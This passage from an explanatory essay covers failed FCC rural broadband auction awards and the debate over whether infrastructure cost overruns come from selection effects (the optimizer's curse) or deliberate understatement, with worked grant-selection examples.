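The FCC took 20 months to refuse LTD and Starlink, and three years to settle their appeals within the agency. During that time the areas they had won had no network, and the auction had no reserve list of losing bidders who could replace them. Drew Garner and Janie Dunning, who wrote the Benton Institute's analysis, told Telecompetitor that every failed award had blocked "a different and potentially more viable project". But some of the losing bidders might have failed the review too.

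Viasat, a rival satellite company, asked the FCC in January 2021 to auction Starlink's areas again and let it offer a faster-responding service. The FCC dismissed the request as moot in December 2023 because by then it had permanently refused Starlink the subsidy.

The losses varied by state. In nine states, at least three-quarters of the locations with a winning bid lost that bid. California lost more than $650 million in subsidies for over 340,000 locations.

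Most areas whose awards failed before authorization could get funding from a newer federal programme, the roughly $42 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, but they will wait longer for service. Carriers that the FCC authorized in 2021 are due to reach all their locations by the end of 2027, whereas BEAD projects are expected to finish in 2030 or later, according to *Broadband Deployment* (2026) from GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

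Areas that lost their provider late may be left without BEAD funding. Broadband Breakfast's *RDOF Default Leaves Some Rural Areas Without BEAD Path* (2026) describes an Arkansas cooperative that gave up 13 groups of locations. Providers had to report withdrawals by 6 June 2025 for the affected locations to stay eligible for BEAD, and hundreds of locations were not reported in time.

Keeping a runner-up in reserve would have shortened the wait. If each winner has a one-in-three chance of failing and each failure delays service by three years, the average location waits an extra year. If the FCC reviewed a runner-up for each area at the same time, with the same independent chance of failing, the average extra wait would fall to four months. The FCC would have up to twice as many plans to review, and the runners-up would have to keep their offers open while costs rose. Leaving the runners-up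 unreviewed would save work but, as explained earlier, weaken deterrence.

Lighter penalties are another way to free areas sooner. According to Community Networks' *FCC Rejects Broader Relief For Growing List Of RDOF Defaulters*, a coalition of providers and consumer groups asked for reduced penalties or an amnesty, so that companies unable to deliver would give up their areas in time for those areas to receive other funding. The FCC declined to grant a blanket amnesty.

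Savage Communications in Minnesota asked the FCC to waive or reduce its repayment, partly because the state had rejected a route that overlapped a burial ground. The FCC replied in its 2026 order that companies might have bid differently if they had known it would soften the penalties, so leniency would undermine the auction. An exception could help residents now, but it would reward companies that had bid without investigating such obstacles and lead future bidders to expect exceptions too.

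### What changed afterwards

BEAD replaced the national auction with a process in which states and territories choose the providers. One consultant told Telecompetitor that the process had gone from too little vetting to "overly cumbersome rules". Stricter vetting before an award reduces the risk of committing an area to a winner that can't build, but it also delays good projects.

In October 2025 the federal agency in charge of BEAD began requiring providers to certify that they won't accept other federal money to build or run the funded networks for at least ten years. The requirement is meant to select projects that can support themselves, but the certification is another claim by a company that wants the grant. GAO found that the agency had not explained when states could ask providers for the data needed to monitor this, and recommended in August 2026 that it do so. The agency agreed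 with the recommendation.

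## Judging past results and discounting new claims

After some years, the foundation can compare what its winners promised with what they delivered. Suppose the average winner taught 195 fewer adults than it had claimed. If five honest charities competed each time, the optimizer's curse alone would produce that shortfall if their forecasting errors had a standard deviation of 190 adults. The shortfall would be the same if the standard deviation were 100 and each charity exaggerated by 112 adults, as in the tournament model. The losing charities never ran their classes, so the foundation has no results from them that it might use to work out which explanation is right.

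### The case for deception in transport projects

Researchers have argued over this problem for more than twenty years, using data on the costs of roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. An underestimated cost works like an inflated claim because it makes a project look like better value. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared estimated and actual construction costs, adjusted for inflation, for 258 projects worth $90 billion. They used the estimates available when the authorities decided to build.

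| Type of project | Number | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% |
| Roads | 167 | 20% |
| All | 258 | 28% |

Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors argued that honest mistakes could not explain this, because they would have produced overestimates about as often as underestimates. Forecasters would also have learned from honest mistakes, yet estimates had not improved in 70 years. The researchers rejected unintended optimism as an explanation because a whole profession was unlikely to stay too optimistic for that long.

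After rejecting other explanations for low cost estimates, Flyvbjerg and colleagues were left with deliberate understatement, which they called lying. American cities compete for a limited pool of federal transit grants, so a city that reports a project's full cost may lose the grant to another city. The researchers did not claim final proof, and proposed interviewing many more forecasters about their intentions.

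Martin Wachs interviewed planners, engineers and economists in the United States, who repeatedly told him they had to "cook" forecasts until the numbers satisfied their superiors. One planner had lowered the costs and raised the passenger numbers several times for a local politician. Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial. *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg 2013, first published in 2009) adds interviews from Britain. One planner there said, "You will often as a planner know the real costs," but explained that high costs reduce the chance of national funding.

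Flyvbjerg concludes that the projects that look best on paper turn out worst, meaning that they have the largest overruns and shortfalls. One of his examples is the Channel Tunnel, whose investors were told that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Construction went 80% over budget, and revenue was half the forecast. But the project that disappoints most isn't necessarily the worst choice, as the tournament model showed for larger fields.

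### How selection produces the same record

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, prove that honest mistakes among chosen projects need not scatter around zero. They assume that estimates are right on average across all candidates and that a better estimate makes a project more likely to go ahead. Their proof has three steps:

1. If the bar for approval is so low that every project passes, the chosen projects are simply all the projects, and their average error is zero.
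2. Raising the bar removes the projects with the least flattering errors first, among projects of any given true value. The average error of those that remain therefore becomes more flattering.
3. The chosen projects are therefore overestimated on average whenever the bar excludes anything, and a higher bar makes the overestimate larger.

The result holds even if politics or chance also affects the decision, as long as the estimates have some influence. It also means that if a government reacts to disappointing projects by demanding better figures on paper, the projects it picks will be better on average but will fall further short of their estimates.

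Eliasson and Fosgerau used simulations to see how large the effect might be, starting with 461 road and rail proposals shortlisted for Sweden's 2010–2021 investment plan. They treated the official costs and benefits as true and added random errors to create the estimates a decision maker would see. They then chose the 100 proposals with the highest estimated benefit-cost ratios (total benefits divided by cost). In another simulation, they copied the list ten times and chose the tenth with the highest estimated ratios.

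| Standard deviation of errors | Proposals chosen | Average cost overrun | Average overestimate of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 of 461 | about 15% | about 15% |
| 0.5 | 100 of 461 | about 30% | about 30% |
| 0.4 | 461 of 4,610 | almost 40% | almost 30% |

An error of 0.3 here means that a typical estimate is off by roughly 30%. Eliasson and Fosgerau cite 21 earlier studies, taken from a Swedish review, in which average overruns ranged from 0% to 50%. Honest errors of this size could account for most of those averages.

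The large share of projects with overruns doesn't prove deception either. In the running example, an honest winner among five falls short of its claim five times in six (83%), close to the 86% of transport projects that cost more than estimated.

The simulation shows what selection could do, but it doesn't measure the actual effect, because Eliasson and Fosgerau had to assume the size of the errors. Nobody records outcomes for rejected projects. The effect also depends on decision makers using the estimates, and some studies in Norway and Sweden found little sign that benefit-cost ratios affected which projects went ahead. Eliasson and Fosgerau reply that money is scarce, so predicted cost almost always matters, and that planners drop many ideas before anyone publishes an estimate. They also accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception. They write that they reject Flyvbjerg's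 argument for deception but cannot refute his conclusion.

Their proof doesn't answer the argument about learning. Forecasters see outcomes only for the projects that go ahead, and 70 years of overruns should have taught them to add a margin to every estimate. Deliberate understatement would explain why they didn't, but a story Flyvbjerg tells suggests a more innocent reason. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team that expected to finish writing a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months. When asked about similar teams, an expert on the team recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. The team carried on and took eight more years. The expert hadn't used this knowledge in the forecast, and had nothing obvious to gain by leaving it out.

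### The later dispute

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attacked the 2002 study from another direction. They called the choice between error and lie a false dichotomy that ignores how authorities procure large projects. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, answered their main objections:

- The critics wanted to measure overruns from the budget in the construction contract, which comes later and is usually more accurate. The reply accepts this for judging contractors, but the 2002 study asked whether politicians had good information when they decided to build.
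- The critics said that the sample did not represent all projects. The reply notes that the original paper had said so itself. It had also argued that the true overruns were probably larger, since managers of badly run projects have reason to withhold their figures.
- The critics blamed changes in a project's scope and complexity. The reply says that planners know such changes are likely and keep underestimating them, through either overconfidence or intent.

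The reply also denies that the 2002 paper treated error and lying as exclusive alternatives. But it repeats that paper's argument that honest errors would be close to random, with overestimates about as common as underestimates. Eliasson and Fosgerau had shown five years earlier that honest errors need not balance out in this way among projects that someone has selected. In a second exchange, Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) argued in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* that the evidence for explaining overruns by the planning fallacy, the tendency to make optimistic plans despite knowing how similar ones turned out, relies on flawed methods.

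Flyvbjerg has since acknowledged the selection problem in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021), a study of 2,062 public investments in 104 countries. He and Bester write that their data may contain selection bias even if the estimates were honest, because nobody can record an overrun on a project that never happened. For rail, actual costs averaged 1.40 times the estimate and actual benefits 0.66 times. The predicted benefit-cost ratio was therefore about 2.1 times the real one (1.40/0.66), an overestimate of roughly 110%. Across the eight types of investment, the overestimate ranged from about 50% to 200%.

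Combining the Swedish simulation's cost and benefit errors in the same way gives overestimates of about 32%, 69% and 82%. Honest errors of that size could therefore explain the lower part of the range but not the top, though larger errors or stricter selection would explain more.

Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that cost-benefit analysis, as practised, is "worse than worthless" because it gives decision makers false confidence. Their figures don't support a conclusion that strong, because estimates can be far too high on average and still rank projects well. In the Swedish simulation, the chosen projects had much higher true benefit-cost ratios than a random selection, even when the errors were large.

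Flyvbjerg's more recent view of the causes is also less absolute. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, a 2022 overview, proposes that bias in large, politically important projects comes mainly from misrepresentation, though honest optimism probably contributes. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) says misrepresentation matters less where political and organisational pressure is low.

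### Swedish projects from first plan to completion

Some of the disagreement depends on which estimate counts as the claim. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) follows Swedish projects from their first appearance in the national investment plan. The government revises this plan every four years, and a project must pass three decisions before construction starts.

Estimated costs rose by almost 60% on average between a project's first plan and the point where it was ready to build. Among the 276 projects completed between 2004 and 2022, costs rose by only 4% on average after the final go-ahead. The earlier *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) also found that overruns arose mainly before construction began. Overruns in the Netherlands were about as common as underruns, but larger on average.

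The Swedish government rarely cancels a project once it is in the plan, so in practice it chooses projects by their first estimates. An official who looked only at the last estimate, which comes after that choice, would conclude that the forecasts were fairly accurate. Eliasson calls this reluctance to cancel "lock-in" and considers it the root of the problem. Once a project is locked in, a landowner or town whose cooperation it needs can demand expensive additions, and planners have little reason to look for a cheaper design.

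The most common change in cost was close to zero, and half of the projects rose by 20% or less or became cheaper, but a few rose enormously. Eliasson infers that early estimates give a project's most likely cost rather than its average cost. This can cause overruns without selection or lying. Suppose a tunnel has a 70% chance of costing 100 and a 30% chance of costing 200 because of bad rock. Its most likely cost is 100, but its average is 130. A planner who always reports the most likely cost will be right 70% of the time and still have an average overrun of 30%.

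Eliasson doubts that the Swedish Transport Administration has much reason to understate costs, because its budget doesn't depend on the estimates for individual projects. Towns and businesses that would benefit from a project do have a reason, and the government sometimes orders the agency to include one before anyone has assessed it in detail. He thinks the cause of underestimates matters little in practice, because the government should respond the same way regardless, by investigating more projects than it can build and cancelling those whose estimates get worse. But a chooser still needs to know the cause when deciding whether to punish someone or how much to deduct from the next claim.

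### Tests that can separate the causes

The easiest test compares what winners delivered with the average claim across all applicants, since the foundation already has the losing claims on file. If claims are right on average, the average claim equals the average true value, and winners chosen for their high claims should do better than that average. If they do worse, claims must be too high in general.

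In the example at the start of this section, the honest charities with poor forecasts would claim 300 on average, and their winners would teach 354. The exaggerating charities would claim 412 on average, but their winners would teach only 382, so the test would detect the exaggeration. It would miss a smaller exaggeration, such as 50 per charity, because the average claim would then be 350 and winners who taught 382 would pass.

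A more sensitive test compares the actual shortfall with the one selection alone would cause. With five applicants and honest errors of 100, the earlier formula gives a shortfall of 82 adults, which leaves 113 of the actual 195 unexplained. But the officer needs to know the size of the errors, which is easy to underestimate. As Arbuzov points out, the formula requires the whole error, not just the part that varies between repeated estimates. If a charity always uses the same outdated census, a second forecast won't reveal that mistake. The officer would then blame exaggeration for some of the shortfall that selection caused.

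She can learn more by investigating some of the rejected proposals. Selection pushes the winners' errors up and the losers' errors down, whereas exaggeration by everyone pushes both up. The next table shows how much claims exceed true values on average in the running example.

| | All honest | Everyone adds 100 adults |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 82 | 182 |
| Each of the other four | −21 | 79 |

Honest losers would have taught slightly more adults than they promised. The officer can't observe this directly, but she can estimate each proposal's value from scratch. If her estimates are about as accurate as the charities' own, and she picks one loser from each of sixteen contests, the average gap between her estimates and the charities' promises will have a standard error of about 34 adults. The two columns differ by 100, so sixteen would usually be enough to distinguish them.

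This test works less well if someone has already screened the applicants. Eliasson and Fosgerau find it hard to imagine a list of transport projects that hasn't already been screened, since a traffic forecast for a large project can cost several hundred thousand euros. If a charity's board puts forward only the most promising of ten ideas, even the losing claims may be too high without anyone being dishonest.

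None of these tests can distinguish lying from shared optimism. To do that, the officer has to compare the number a charity submitted with the number it believed. She could ask for the forecast spreadsheet and its earlier versions, or for the budget the charity gave its own trustees. If the trustees expected 350 adults and the charity put 460 in its application, the application exceeded the internal forecast by 110, whatever the classes later achieve. A charity may have a good reason to revise a forecast, so she would also need to ask what changed. The interviews by Wachs and in Britain provide this kind of evidence. They show that some planners knowingly submitted false figures, but not how much of the average overrun came from doing so.

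Independent forecasts help too, if the chooser gets them for every proposal before choosing. A consistent gap between the proposers' numbers and the independent ones points to inflated claims. A fall in overruns after independent review begins is harder to interpret. Eliasson cites research showing that external checks of cost estimates in Norway greatly reduced overruns. The checks may have discouraged understatement, but better estimates also reduce the optimizer's curse. If the officer averaged each honest claim in the running example with an equally accurate independent forecast, the winner's average shortfall would fall from 82 adults to 47, even though nobody had exaggerated.

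Comparing more and less competitive funding has the same difficulty. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggested comparing projects that compete for approval with those that receive money by formula, as most American highways do. They thought this difference in funding might explain why roads had smaller overruns than rail. Competition gives proposers more reason to exaggerate, but it also makes selection stricter, which increases the shortfall even among projects whose proposers were honest.

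Changing only the penalty would be more informative. The foundation could run similar competitions in several regions and announce a penalty twice as severe in half of them, chosen at random. In the tournament model with five charities, exaggeration would fall from 112 adults to 65 and the average shortfall from 195 to 147. If all the charities were honest, the shortfall shouldn't change, unless the threat made them forecast more cautiously.

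Eliasson and Fosgerau propose a test that uses data only from completed projects. If errors simply add to true values, selection should make the overestimate largest for the projects that turn out worst, because a poor project is chosen only if a large error makes it look good. But proposers would also have to exaggerate most to get poor projects chosen, so finding this pattern would support the selection model without ruling out exaggeration.

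### Discounting a new claim

Once the officer has an idea of how much charities exaggerate, she can correct a claim in two steps:

1. Subtract the exaggeration she expects from this kind of charity in a contest of this size.
2. Move the result part of the way towards the average true value, using the Bayesian correction described earlier.

In the running example, the average winner of the five-charity tournament claims 576. Subtracting 112 leaves 464, and halving the distance to 300 gives 382, which is what such a winner teaches on average. Halving the distance first and then subtracting 112 would give 326.

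Differences in how much charities exaggerate add more noise to their claims. If exaggeration varies as much as true values and honest errors do, the second step should keep a third of the distance instead of half. If subtracting the average exaggeration leaves 464, this step would then reduce it to 355.

A chooser who can't separate the two causes can still discount a new claim by the average shortfall of past winners. Reference class forecasting uses the same idea to predict a project's cost from the results of similar completed projects. It adds an amount, called an uplift, to the planners' estimate. In the British figures that Flyvbjerg reports, the uplift for a rail project is 40% if the investor accepts an even chance of an overrun, and 68% if the investor accepts only a one-in-ten chance. For a project estimated at £4 billion, that adds £1.6 billion or about £2.7 billion.

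An uplift based on completed projects already includes the effect of selection, so the chooser shouldn't correct for selection again. If the officer subtracted 195 from a claim of 576 and then halved the distance to 300, she would expect about 341 adults instead of 382. A fixed deduction is also too small for very high claims. Subtracting 195 from a claim of 700 gives 505, while the two-step method gives 444.

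### When a deduction changes the choice

Subtracting 112 from all five claims, or cutting each by a quarter, doesn't change their order. Eliasson makes the same point about uplifts, which can make a transport budget right on average but don't change the ranking of projects of the same type.

A uniform deduction can still change the decision if there is a default. Suppose the default is to renew the grant of the evening school, which teaches 400 adults. A charity that claims 576 looks better, but if the officer corrects that claim to 382, she should renew the school's grant.

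Deducting a different amount for each class of charity can change which charity wins. Suppose the officer has learned that new charities add 200 adults to their claims on average and established ones add 50. A new charity claims 560 and an established one claims 470. The deductions reduce these claims to 360 and 420. Halving each figure's distance from 300 then gives 330 and 360, so the established charity should win.

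The same can happen with transport projects. Suppose a railway and a road would bring equal benefits and are estimated to cost 100 and 110. Adding the average overruns from the 2002 study, 45% for rail and 20% for roads, raises the estimates to 145 and 132, making the road cheaper.

Classes have to reflect real differences in how proposers estimate, and proposers must not be able to switch classes easily. If the foundation deducts more from new charities, a new charity can avoid the larger deduction by applying through an established partner. An honest new charity also has 200 adults deducted from its claim because other new charities fell short of theirs. And if new charities fell further short mainly because they had to beat stronger competition, the officer would be mistaking a selection effect for dishonesty.

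There is some evidence that uplifts work. Eliasson cites a study that found cost overruns fell after Britain introduced reference class forecasting. Part of any such fall is automatic, because a larger budget is harder to exceed. He also reports that project managers tend to treat the first estimate as an amount they may spend, so a larger estimate could weaken their incentive to save.

Some economists and planners have defended low estimates on these grounds. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that a low estimate can lead a government to build something that isn't worth its real cost, or to pass over a better project.

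### Why proposers keep exaggerating

Charities that know about the deduction still have the same reason to exaggerate. The officer subtracts 112 from every claim, so adding another ten adults moves a charity up the ranking as much as before. The penalty hasn't changed either, so in the tournament model each charity still adds 112, and the officer's estimate of the winner is now correct on average.

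If one charity stopped exaggerating while its four rivals continued to add 112, the officer would still deduct 112 from its honest claim, and its chance of winning would fall from 20% to about 7%.

With a deduction, an honest charity may have to exaggerate to win the grant. Suppose the evening school teaches 320 adults and a charity honestly estimates that it would teach 350. Corrected for selection alone, that estimate becomes 325, so the charity deserves the grant. But if it writes 350 on the form, the officer subtracts 112, halves the distance to 300 and expects only 269. To beat the school, the charity has to claim more than 452.

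To discourage exaggeration, the officer has to penalize the charity responsible. She could deduct more from a charity's future claims if she finds that it has exaggerated, but she would need evidence of what it believed, such as its private budget. If she relied on its past shortfall instead, an honest charity that had won before would enter the next contest with an average handicap of 82 adults.
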